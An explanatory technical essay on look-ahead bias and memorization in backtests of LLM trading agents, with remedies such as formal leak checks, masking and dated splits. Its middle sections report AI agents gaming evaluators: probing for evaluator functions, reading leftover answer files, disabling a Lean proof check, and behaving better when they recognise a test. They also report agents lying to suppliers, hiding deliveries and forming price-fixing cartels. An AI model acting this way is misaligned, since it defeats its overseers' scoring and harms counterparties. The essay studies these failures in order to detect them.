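Look-ahead means that a simulated decision uses information that did not yet exist. It often comes from confusing two dates. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, distinguishes a datum's reference time, the moment it describes, from its availability, the moment someone could first have read it. For example, a company might publish its first-quarter profit on 28 April and correct the figure in August. A backtest that files the corrected figure under 31 March, the end of the quarter, gives it to the agent months early.

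Ordinary calculations can also leak information about future prices. Builders often rescale a price series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute the average over 2020 to 2025, an agent trading in January 2020 can see that the current price is far below it and infer that prices will rise.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports a leak of this kind from a real research project. Zhang's system tested 138 hypotheses about Bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. Only one passed the formal tests, and it relied on trading volume from the period whose outcome it was supposed to predict.

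News is especially easy to misplace in time because many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. A headline that appears at 16:05 in New York then shares a row with that day's 16:00 close, and a strategy that trades at the close reacts to news from five minutes later. Wang measured the effect on data from 2026 with a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut.

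The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade over 444 trades, or $32 on a $10,000 position, when headlines were joined by calendar date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades when Wang replayed the headlines by publication time and traded from the next open. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points per trade by calendar date and lost 8.3 by publication time.

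This comparison changes both when the rule sees the news and the price at which it trades. Wang separated the two in a second experiment with LLM agents. Two models traded three market periods with three seeds each, once with headlines released by publication time and once with the evening's headlines included early. Orders filled at the next open in both versions. The early headlines didn't measurably help. Total returns with them were 1.4 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4.4 to +1.9.

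The likely reason is that the next open already reflected the evening's news. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company reports good results at 16:05, and the next day the stock opens at $104 and closes at $104.50. A simulator that fills the order at the first close credits the agent with a 4.5% gain, while one that fills it at the open credits only 0.5%, even if the agent saw the results early. When Wang measured returns from the earlier close, the agents' decisions in stocks with evening news still beat the market by only 0.53% over five days, which was not statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't show that a calendar-date join inflates every agent's score. The headline rule profited because it traded directly on the kind of news that companies often release after hours.

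### Prices, costs and the list of stocks

A strategy that needs the closing price to make its decision normally cannot trade at that price, so the simulator should compute the signal after the close and trade at the next open or later. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none of the 14 where the question applied fully documented when each input became available and how signals turned into trades.

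None of the 14 fully documented its trading costs either, and seven reported nothing about them. These costs can be large enough to decide the result. Xu and colleagues cite a rerun of TradingAgents, a system of several cooperating LLM agents, on five stocks over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Costs matter most for strategies that trade often. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rate the tone of each headline and ranked stocks by the result. The ranking had a small but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns, even with correct publication times. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day. A cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale, less than the simulator's basic charge of 5, would have erased the gap in returns between the top and bottom groups.

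Like MadEvolve's backtest, Wang's simulator also charges for market impact. The extra cost per dollar traded is

daily volatility × √(order size / average daily trading volume).

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume costs an extra 2 basis points, and an order for 1% of the volume costs an extra 20. The simulator rejects larger orders.

Overestimating costs can eliminate a good strategy. Zhang rejected two candidates because they failed at double the assumed cost, although nobody had measured the actual cost. Zhang's system now reports the breakeven cost with each result so that a trader can compare it with real quotes.

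The list of permitted stocks can leak information about the future before trading begins. Wang's list of companies that stayed large is one example. FinCon, another multi-agent trading system, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined, so a company could qualify because of news coverage during the test. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how much this changed the returns.

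A stock list chosen with hindsight can visibly affect the results. In Wang's runs, the stocks the agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%. A builder who looked only at the purchases might conclude that the agents had skill. An equal holding of every stock on the list is a fairer benchmark than the fund because it benefits from the same hindsight.

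The more thorough remedy is to reconstruct the list of companies as it stood on each date, including those that later failed. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, does part of this. Every 21 trading days, the simulator selects the 200 most heavily traded stocks of the preceding 63 days, so it uses no future trading volumes. But it selects them from a fixed, present-day list of 453 companies, only eight of which left the market during the sample, so most of the failures are still missing.

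### Replaying a run with a different future

A builder can test for look-ahead by changing the data after a given day and checking whether earlier prompts change. Wang's check starts from a finished run in which the simulator recorded every prompt and reply. It replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the recorded replies, so it doesn't need to call the model again. If any prompt up to that day differs from the original by even one byte, later information has reached the agent.

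To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each of three market periods, 48 leaks in all. By default, the check makes its cuts after 30%, 55% and 80% of the period. Wang also tried moving each cut to the nearest day the agent made a decision.

| Planted leak | Default cuts, 2026 | Default cuts, 2020 and 2022 | Cuts on decision days, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
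| News joined by calendar date | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Next day's return in the prompt | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times four hours early | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Some headlines dated three days early | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

The check missed leaks in 2026 because the agents decided only on every fifth trading day. A leak that reaches only one day ahead changes a prompt only if the cut falls on the day of that prompt, and none of the three cuts in 2026 fell on a decision day. Three cuts placed at random would all miss the decision days about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). With the cuts on decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms on the unaltered simulator.

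The check misses some errors even when the cuts are in the right place. It compares only what the agent saw, so it doesn't test whether the simulator filled orders at a stale price or charged enough for them. It also assumes the dates in the data are correct. If a supplier has filed a corrected profit figure under the original date, that figure lies before the cut and stays the same in every replay, so the check doesn't catch it. It misses a stock list chosen with hindsight for the same reason.

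Fonseca formalizes the idea behind such checks as temporal non-interference. If two versions of history agree on everything available by decision time t, the system must make the same decision at t in both, even if they differ afterwards. This property covers all possible histories and decision times, while Wang's check compares a few versions of one history.

No program can verify this property for every possible trading system, because the time a piece of data becomes available can depend on the values of other data. For example, a system could release a number only when some calculation finishes. To certify such a system, a checker would have to determine whether an arbitrary calculation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. A test can still find a leak by producing two histories that lead to different decisions, but failing to find one doesn't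 prove that the system has no leaks.

Most real backtests are simpler, because data become available on a schedule that doesn't depend on their values. Closing prices arrive at the close, and company reports arrive on their publication date. For these backtests, Fonseca gives a check that analyses the code without running it, in time proportional to the code's length. The check tracks the earliest time each result could have existed. If a feature combines Monday's closing price with a report published on Tuesday, it isn't available until Tuesday, and the check rejects code that uses it on Monday, even if the code labels it as Monday's.

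In Fonseca's experiments, this check caught all 33 planted leaks. A detector that compares two runs, as Wang's does, missed 18 of them, and one that compares results after splitting the data into differently sized pieces missed all 33. The formal check sometimes rejects harmless code, because it has to treat operations it can't analyse as possible leaks. As Xu and colleagues note, it also needs correct availability dates, and it can't detect knowledge of the future that the model acquired in training.

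### Why later data and statistical corrections miss a leak

A held-out period does not expose a leak if the same simulator runs both periods, because the agent can exploit it in both.

Gencay demonstrated this with a planted oracle, a strategy with access to the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design window, from 2017 to 2021, and 51.5 in the held-out window, from 2022 to 2025. An S&P 500 fund had ratios of 0.98 and 0.67. The oracle's ratios were this high even though the simulator charged it for commissions, spreads, market impact and borrowed shares.

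The oracle's deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) was 1.00, the highest possible value. The DSR estimates the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds what the best of many skill-less trials would show. The oracle also passed a test based on the probability of backtest overfitting. Both statistics are used to check whether a strategy won the search by luck. They correctly indicated that the oracle had not, because its returns were consistently high inside the simulator, but nobody could earn those returns in a market.

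The yearly Sharpe ratio of 34.7 would make anyone suspect a fault. It corresponds to a daily ratio of about 2.2, so if returns were normally distributed, the strategy would lose money on only about four days a year. Gencay suggests treating any two-digit Sharpe ratio as a sign of contaminated data.

A smaller leak would produce more plausible results. If a leak adds 0.05% a day to a portfolio whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, it adds about 0.8 to the yearly Sharpe ratio. That would make a mediocre strategy look attractive in every window the builder tests. Such an advantage can persist. In Wang's headline data, the calendar-date return was higher than the publication-time return in all 12 comparisons, which covered good and bad news about earnings and company outlooks in each of the three periods. More years of data would only have made the false effect more statistically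 significant.

A builder therefore has to remove leaks from the simulator before relying on held-out results or statistical corrections. A forward test on days that have not yet happened rules out this kind of look-ahead, but it comes at the end of the work and takes months.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Telling a model to avoid look-ahead provides little protection if it can still access future data. Gencay's system instead limits the model to a set of validated tools and does not let it write code. The model builds a strategy by calling tools to add features, such as the return over the past 252 days, transform and weight them, and choose the type of portfolio. The system checks every call against a list of permitted features and parameters. Features can refer to earlier days but not later ones, and the list omits the feature that contains the next day's return. A separate engine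 then runs the strategy and delays each trade by a day.

The restriction also made the search more productive. When a call is invalid, the tool returns an error and the model can correct it. In two searches of 100 strategies each, GPT-4.1 produced 99 valid strategies and Claude Sonnet 5 produced 80. In an earlier setup, a model had to write a full strategy without this feedback, and the system rejected all 60 proposals.

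Zhang's current system takes a similar approach. The model returns a short structured document with a hypothesis and a reason, and trusted code interprets it. An earlier version let the model return a Python program, so Zhang had to build a sandbox, a closed environment that kept the program away from passwords and the evaluation code. The current system has no such program to run, so it doesn't need the sandbox.

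The drawback is that each system can test only strategies that its list of features can express. The builder also has to get the list right, because a single faulty feature would contaminate every strategy that uses it. The Kalshi result shows how easily that can happen, since trading volume looks like an ordinary feature. Zhang's system now labels findings that depend on information from the predicted period as descriptive and doesn't count them as evidence.

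### Scoring code within the agent's reach

Some searches need the model to write code, as in MadEvolve and QuantEvolve. If that code runs in the same process as the backtest, it could read the price file beyond the current date, set the commission to zero or overwrite the account's value.

Well-documented cases of an LLM search exploiting a flaw in a trading backtest are hard to find. There is a data artefact in MadEvolve and the Kalshi result, though Zhang does not attribute the Kalshi hypothesis to a language model. The rest of the evidence comes from planted leaks, such as Gencay's oracle, and from other coding tasks, where this behaviour is common.

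*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes the closest parallel, a program search in which Gemini 3.5 Flash was supposed to write algorithms for scheduling transfers between cloud computers. One of its programs searched the list of functions running at the time for names containing words such as "sim" and "eval", then tried to use the evaluator to test several answers and return the best. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01, while those that cheated typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above that level. A trading team could set a similar ceiling on the Sharpe ratio, but it would miss exploits that raise the ratio only modestly.

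In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents working on contract analysis found the expected answers in files left over from earlier runs. They scored 100%, while the same system scored 68.1% in a clean environment without file access. The researchers noticed because the agents had passed one test case that was impossible to pass honestly.

A backtest can also include an impossible case, such as a market with random returns. No strategy has an edge there, so a large and consistent profit points to a fault in the process. Xu and colleagues recommend tests of this kind but warn that they can raise false alarms and don't identify the cause. The best of many versions will also make some money by luck, which can make the profit from a small leak hard to notice.

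Instructions alone do little to stop agents from exploiting the score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) placed optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven leading agents. Its graders judged that 57.1% of runs exploited the score, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

Newer models may cheat less when they recognise a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model also exploited a real flaw in a speed test by doing much of the work outside the timed function. These results are tentative and come from a few days of work, but they suggest that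 good behaviour in an obvious test might not carry over to a long, unattended search.

Running the scoring code on a separate machine helps, but it does not prevent every exploit. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 and found that 69% of the 456 contained an exploit. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof, and it included a setting in its own files that turned off the essential check. An isolated verifier then rebuilt the project with that setting and awarded full marks. A trading strategy could exploit a backtest in the same way if it came with its own cost settings and the backtest accepted them.

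Zheng and colleagues tested six standard isolation methods. A separate verifier removed most of the exposure in four of their seven categories. But no method fixed evaluations that count a failure as a success, or tasks whose success criterion was too weak. A backtest could have the first fault simply because it records a missing price as a day without losses.

Anyone can check a score independently by recomputing it from the agent's orders. Each entry on Wang's leaderboard includes the model's replies, which can be replayed through a clean copy of the simulator. If the return or the Sharpe ratio differs, the claimed score is wrong. This catches an agent that altered its score, but not one that used future prices to choose its orders, because those orders earn the same profit when replayed.

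### Simulated markets that react to the agent

A historical backtest treats prices as fixed, apart from any charge for market impact. Some researchers instead build artificial markets in which simulated traders respond to the agent's orders. These markets represent impact more realistically, but they also let the agent profit by manipulating prices.

Suppose an agent buys 100 shares and pushes the price from $100 to $101, paying $100.50 on average. If nobody reacts, selling the shares pushes the price back to $100, so the agent receives $100.50 on average and gains nothing. But if other traders see the rise and push the price to $103, the agent can sell at an average of $102.50, pushing the price down to $102, and make $200.

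*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes an experiment in which a learning program found this kind of strategy. The market had one stock and 900 simulated traders, who reacted to the stock's assumed fundamental value, its recent price trend and random noise. The program started with random sequences of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It repeatedly kept the most profitable sequences, combined them and made random changes. Over 1,500 generations it ran about 15 million simulations.

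In the winning sequence, the agent bought heavily at the start and drove up the price. Trend-following traders then pushed it higher, and the agent sold them its shares at a profit. Mizuta had not instructed the program to manipulate the market. When he repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the agent's orders, the program learned to buy shares whenever they were below their fundamental value.

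That second strategy also exploited Mizuta's simulator, which valued any shares left at the end at their fundamental value rather than their market price. Buying shares below that value and holding them to the end therefore guaranteed a profit, which it would not do in a real market.

The experiment shows that a search can discover manipulation, but not how often it will. Mizuta ran the full search only once, and every simulation used the same traders with the same random numbers, so the winning sequence of orders was fitted to a single market. The traders could also weight trends up to 100 times as heavily as fundamental value, which may have made them unusually easy to exploit. A builder can check whether a winning sequence profits by moving the market by replaying its orders at the prices that would have occurred without it and seeing whether the profit disappears.

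LLM agents can find dishonest ways to raise a score without any training in the simulator. The company Andon Labs tests agents in simulated businesses. In its original *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a vending machine by researching products, sending emails and managing stock. *Vending-Bench 2* gives each agent $500 and one simulated year, and adds suppliers who may try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the agent in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

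Several models lied to improve that balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that after its supplier refused Claude Opus 5.5 a discount, the model told a rival supplier that it already paid the discounted prices, and the rival matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. In a version where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games.

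Agents could score well without lying. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235 despite its false quotes. Still, a builder who scores agents only on money has no reason to reject a dishonest version that earns more. The agent's own explanations may not reveal the dishonesty either. Ren and colleagues list cases in which trading agents hid or misstated their reasons for a trade, and in which monitors that read the agents' reasoning missed price collusion.

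An agent may know how the simulator works. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It also suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of a test. It still placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th. In a market simulator with a published price formula, however, a model could use the formula to choose its trades, and its profit would then be weak evidence of how it would perform in real markets.

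Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses with *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business, without making any sales. The task was different and much shorter, so the losses do not show that the vending-machine profits were artificial.

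## Handling periods that the model already remembers

Even if a simulator dates every price and headline correctly, the agent may know what happened next because the model's training data may have included it. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives an example from 28 July 2020, when a headline reported that Kodak's stock had tripled on a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients. Asked whether this was good or bad for the stock, a model answered "good" with full confidence, and the stock rose 318% the next day. The model may have inferred that a large loan helps a company, or it may have remembered the surge, which newspapers covered widely.

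Look-ahead checks on data and code don't detect a model's memory of the test period, because they examine what the simulator shows the agent, and the memory is in the model's weights. Testing on a held-out period doesn't detect it either if that period is before the training cutoff, the date when the model's training data ends.

### What models recall

The simplest way to test recall is to ask a model about the past without giving it any data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and 75% had the right direction, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recalled 2022 well, with a correlation of 0.52, while Llama 3.2 3B,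 a much smaller model, recalled almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.06.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) ran a much larger test on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. They asked the model for the value of a given quantity on a given date, using dates from 1990 to early 2025. They also showed it each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, with the date removed, and asked when they had appeared.

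| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Direction of the index implied by those answers | 80.6% correct | 45.7% correct |
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Year of a day's headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |
| Exact date of a day's headlines | 47.0% correct | 7.9% correct |

Whether a model gets the direction of the index's move right is better evidence of memorization than the size of its error. The index rose a lot after October 2023, so a model that keeps repeating old levels will make large errors. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the two previous closes, the average error was small both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), since today's close is usually near yesterday's. The direction was still right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.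 A builder who runs this test should therefore score changes in price rather than price levels.

GPT-4o recalled stock prices most accurately for large companies. In the decade before the cutoff, its average error for month-end prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of stocks and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. LLM trading agents mostly trade large, heavily reported stocks, where memorization is worst.

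### Telling the model not to look

Many builders write a past date into the prompt and tell the model to use no information from after that date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, stock prices and interest-rate decisions, offering several possible answers for each. When measuring knowledge, they left out figures that the model could get right by repeating last month's value. They kept all the interest-rate decisions, but because "unchanged" was correct in 78% of those months, they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight in the score. Chance accuracy was about 27%.

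GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time. Telling it to answer as if the date were the end of the previous month barely changed its accuracy, which was 75%, but reduced the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%. For example, when told that the date was 31 December 2020, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave a prediction of $55.51, which was exactly right.

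Asking the model which facts it remembers does not prevent contamination either. GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it labeled as unknown, so a test that excluded every fact it labeled as known would still be badly contaminated.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even a fall in accuracy would prove little. When a model does badly after such an instruction, its output alone cannot show whether it is making a genuine forecast or imitating someone who doesn't know the answer.

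### How tuning could reward recall

Suppose two prompts each produce forecasts that are right 51% of the time, but one also makes the model recall the outcome in a tenth of its decisions. In remembered years, that prompt will be right 55.9% of the time (0.9 × 51% + 10%). Over 1,000 independent decisions, the gap is more than twice its standard error, so a search would probably select this prompt even though its advantage disappears after the model's training cutoff.

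Tuning prompts on a period the model remembers may favor prompts that let it recall what happened. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured it in a trading agent, but there is evidence that small changes to a prompt can alter recall a great deal. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 2011 to 2023. When the restriction appeared only in the system message, which holds the standing instructions, the model declined to answer once and correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the other quarters. When the restriction appeared in the question itself, the model declined 32 times out of 50 and was right in 67% of the rest. Ranking these two prompts by accuracy would select the one that failed to block recall.

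*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) deliberately searches for prompts that trigger recall, so that a later step can remove it. Its optimizer has a model propose instructions, scores them on S&P 500 outcomes from 2005 to 2015 and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of examples. Despite this aim, the loop closely resembles ordinary prompt tuning on past returns.

There is also evidence that models often don't use what they remember. Although GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022, Wang found that its 20-day forecasts were slightly worse when the prompt gave the companies' real names. An untuned prompt may not lead the model to use its memory, so this result is only weak evidence about a prompt that wins a long search. One way to test whether tuning favors prompts that use recall would be to tune one copy of an agent on remembered years and another on later ones, then give both winning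 prompts the same recall test.

### Testing only after the cutoff

Days after a model's cutoff provide the cleanest test, but there are few of them. Wang's most recent market period ends on 11 November 2026, and the vendor of Claude Haiku 5.5 gives the model's cutoff as June 2026. That leaves about four and a half months, over which an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.6. The clean window also differs between models, shrinks with every new release, and may not contain a falling market.

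It is uncertain exactly where a model's memory ends. Qian and colleagues estimated this point as the last quarter in which a model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its earlier level and chance. For GPT-5, the estimate matched the vendor's stated cutoff, the third quarter of 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy had fallen to chance by the second half of 2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Treating the ten quarters from then to the cutoff as unseen would be risky, because a model that has forgotten monthly statistics may still remember a crash or a merger. The model's public release date is a stricter boundary than the stated cutoff, since its original weights cannot contain anything published after that date.

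Some researchers report a long test on remembered years and add a short one after the model's training cutoff to show that the results hold. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that this comparison has little power when the second sample is small. Suppose a model is right in 60% of remembered months and would be right in 50% of new ones. With 17 new months, the standard error is 12 percentage points, so a test would usually miss the 10-point drop. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 200 independent observations. If the later sample is large enough to be informative, its result should be the main one reported.

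A live test avoids remembered outcomes altogether, but the builder has to wait for it.

### Hiding names and dates

Masking replaces names and dates with neutral labels so the model cannot connect the data to what it remembers. It lets developers keep using old years, including those with market crashes. How well it works depends on what else the prompt contains.

Long texts are hard to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of company earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It succeeded for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, for 66% of calls by large companies and for 31% of those by small ones. It also named the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls. It identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a masked statement that mentioned little more than production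 delays, a retail division and design centers.

Masking hides a company's identity better when the text is short. From a single masked headline, the model identified 7.5% of the largest companies, barely more than the 7.0% it would have got by always naming the company with the most news. But an agent usually sees many headlines. Given a month of headlines about one company, GPT-4o recognised the seven largest technology firms 70% of the time.

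*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a benchmark that gives agents only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, for the 300 large Chinese stocks in the CSI300 index. The benchmark can show real names and dates, hide either one, or hide both. When names are hidden, each stock has an alias, such as asset_0006, that stays the same throughout a run and changes in the next. When the agent requests data about an alias, the program looks up the real stock and returns the result under the alias, so the agent never sees the real name.

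To test the mask, Zhu and colleagues showed ten leading models 200 masked examples and asked them to identify each stock and date. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model did this and also placed the date within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases. This is a strong result, but the models were still using some clue, since five random guesses among 300 stocks would include the right one only 1.7% of the time.

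The comparison of masked and named trading used one model, Step-3.5-Flash, over ten windows of about 43 trading days, with five random seeds each. The figures are median total returns.

| What the agent could see | Real names and dates | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stock labels and its own account only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A table of price-based indicators | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Search tools for price data | −2.11% | −1.83% |

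In the first row the agent had no market data. It still traded when it saw real names, losing a little, but stayed in cash when they were hidden, so the names alone were enough to cause trades. In the other two rows, hiding the names changed returns by less than a third of a percentage point but changed the agent's explanations much more. With names visible, the agent justified one purchase by calling Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", a description that prices could not have provided, while with names hidden it cited recent returns and volatility. Since the comparison covers one model that lost money in both conditions, it can't show how much memory would help a stronger or more heavily tuned agent.

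BlindTrade, a system for US stocks, also masks news. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, replaced tickers with codes and removed words such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" from headlines. Four LLM agents scored each masked stock, and a separately trained program turned the scores into a portfolio of 20 stocks. From January to August 2025, its Sharpe ratio averaged 1.40 across 20 random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.22, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.64. That standard deviation does not include the uncertainty from testing on only 145 trading days, which gives a standard error of about 1.3. In a second test, with earlier training data and different settings, the ratio for 2024 and 2025 together was 0.69, below the fund's 1.06.

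Jeon and Lee acknowledge that they did not run the system with real names, so these figures don't show what masking achieved. To check for leaks, they shuffled the predictions among stocks, and the correlation with returns vanished. This shows that the predictions contained information about returns, but the correlation would also vanish if that information came from the model's memory.

Prices can also reveal a masked period. Wang's blind runs hide the dates and rescale every price to start at 100, but the 2020 data still shows the market losing a third of its value in 23 trading days and then recovering to a new high. A model that has read about the Covid crash might recognise it. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) went further. They hid instruments and dates and sorted each of 178 indicators into ten coarse levels. They note that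 they did not test whether a model could still identify the period.

Heavier masking also changes the task. In 43 pairs of Wang's runs, agents that saw real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because they held more stock. In 38 of the pairs, their returns also moved more closely with the market. An agent tuned on masked data may therefore take a different amount of risk once it sees real names, so the builder should keep the mask when the agent trades live. In work by Glasserman and Lin, cited by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, anonymising headlines improved forecasts within the training period, apparently because the model's general knowledge about a company had interfered with the forecasts.

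### Models trained only on older text

Another approach is to train a model only on text written before a chosen date, so it can't have memorized any later year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a family of such models, including one trained on no text written after 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing.

Date-restricted models can do simple financial tasks. In *DatedGPT* (2026), models rated 61,290 days of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral. For a date-restricted model with four billion parameters, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 29.6 basis points higher. The figures for two ordinary models of similar size, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-4B, were 35.3 and 26.9 basis points. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that look-ahead had only a modest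 effect on predicting returns from news.

That is reassuring for a narrow task with small models, but less so for agents built on leading models, which remember more. The date-restricted models are also far too weak to replace those. Qian and colleagues tested several with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that they often chose the first option whatever the question. Even with a scoring method that avoided this, their accuracy was near chance both before and after their cutoffs. A builder could use such a model to check whether a simple news signal existed in 2008, but not to learn how an agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra would have traded that year.

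### Removing recall from the answer

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* keeps the strong model and tries to suppress its memory as it writes. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The method computes these scores twice, once with the full financial data and once with a prompt that triggers recall, and subtracts the second set from the first. Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 with the data, and at 1.5 and 0 with the recall prompt. After full subtraction, "buy" has 0.5 and "sell" has 1, so the agent sells.

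The method can remove too much. If the data in the example really did favour buying, the method has removed a sound judgement because it agreed with what happened. It can also remove too little, since subtraction has no effect on memories that the recall prompt fails to bring up. A prompt tuned on outcomes from 2005 to 2015 may not work as well for other years. The builder also needs access to the model's word scores, which many commercial services restrict.

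No remedy is complete, but a builder can check whether a winning version depends on recall. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* starts by asking the model about each company and outcome date without showing it the headline. The builder can then compare the agent's decisions on outcomes the model recalls with its decisions on those it doesn't. If the profit comes mostly from the recalled outcomes, memory is a likely explanation, though well-known companies may also be easier to forecast. The check should use both the tuned prompt and a neutral one, because the tuned prompt may trigger recall that the neutral one doesn't.

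## Dividing history into periods for tuning, selection and final testing

A clean simulator and a masked prompt control what the agent can see on a given day. The builder also has to decide which days to use for developing the agent and which for testing it. The builder usually divides history into three periods in date order, using the first to fit whatever the agent learns, the second to compare finished versions and choose one, and the third to test that version. The first two periods make up the tuning period, and the third is the held-out period.

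### One history cut into three

Take an agent that predicts each stock's return over the next 20 trading days, and a history that runs from 2015 to 2025.

| Dates | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2015 to 31 December 2020 | 6 years | Training: fit forecasts, weights, prompts and memories |
| 1 January to 28 February 2021 | 38 trading days | Gap |
| 1 March 2021 to 31 December 2022 | 22 months | Selection: compare versions and keep one |
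| 1 January to 28 February 2023 | 39 trading days | Gap |
| 1 March 2023 to 31 December 2025 | 34 months | Final test, run once |

The periods are separated by gaps because the outcome of each prediction is known only later. For example, the outcome of a prediction made on 31 December 2020 depends on prices up to 1 February 2021. If the selection period began in the first week of January, an agent trained on that prediction and its outcome would already have learned something about January's prices. Removing training examples whose outcomes run into the next period is called purging. A gap of 20 trading days would be enough here, and two months leave a margin.

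An agent's prompts and notes must respect time order, just as its price data must. Xu and colleagues point out that it is invalid to replay a prompt on earlier days if it was revised using later feedback. An agent that carries notes from 2020 into a test on 2017 has look-ahead bias, even if the simulator dates every price correctly.

An annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.74 over 22 months and about 0.59 over 34 months, so moving months from one period to the other makes the first period's estimate less precise and the second's more precise. When a language model makes the decisions, the final test should also start after the model's training cutoff, which rules out the dates in this table for any recent model.

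### What goes wrong with randomly chosen days

In many machine-learning tasks, people validate a model on a random sample of the data. With market data, the training set can then reveal most of the validation outcomes. Suppose daily returns are pure noise, so no forecast can work. The 20-day return starting on Tuesday still shares 19 of its 20 days with the one starting on Monday, so the two have a correlation of 0.95. If the builder sets aside a random fifth of the days for validation, 96% of those days have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The indicators also hardly change from one day to the next, so a flexible model can match each validation day to its neighbour and repeat the neighbour's outcome. Its forecasts could have a correlation above 0.9 with the validation returns but zero with future returns.

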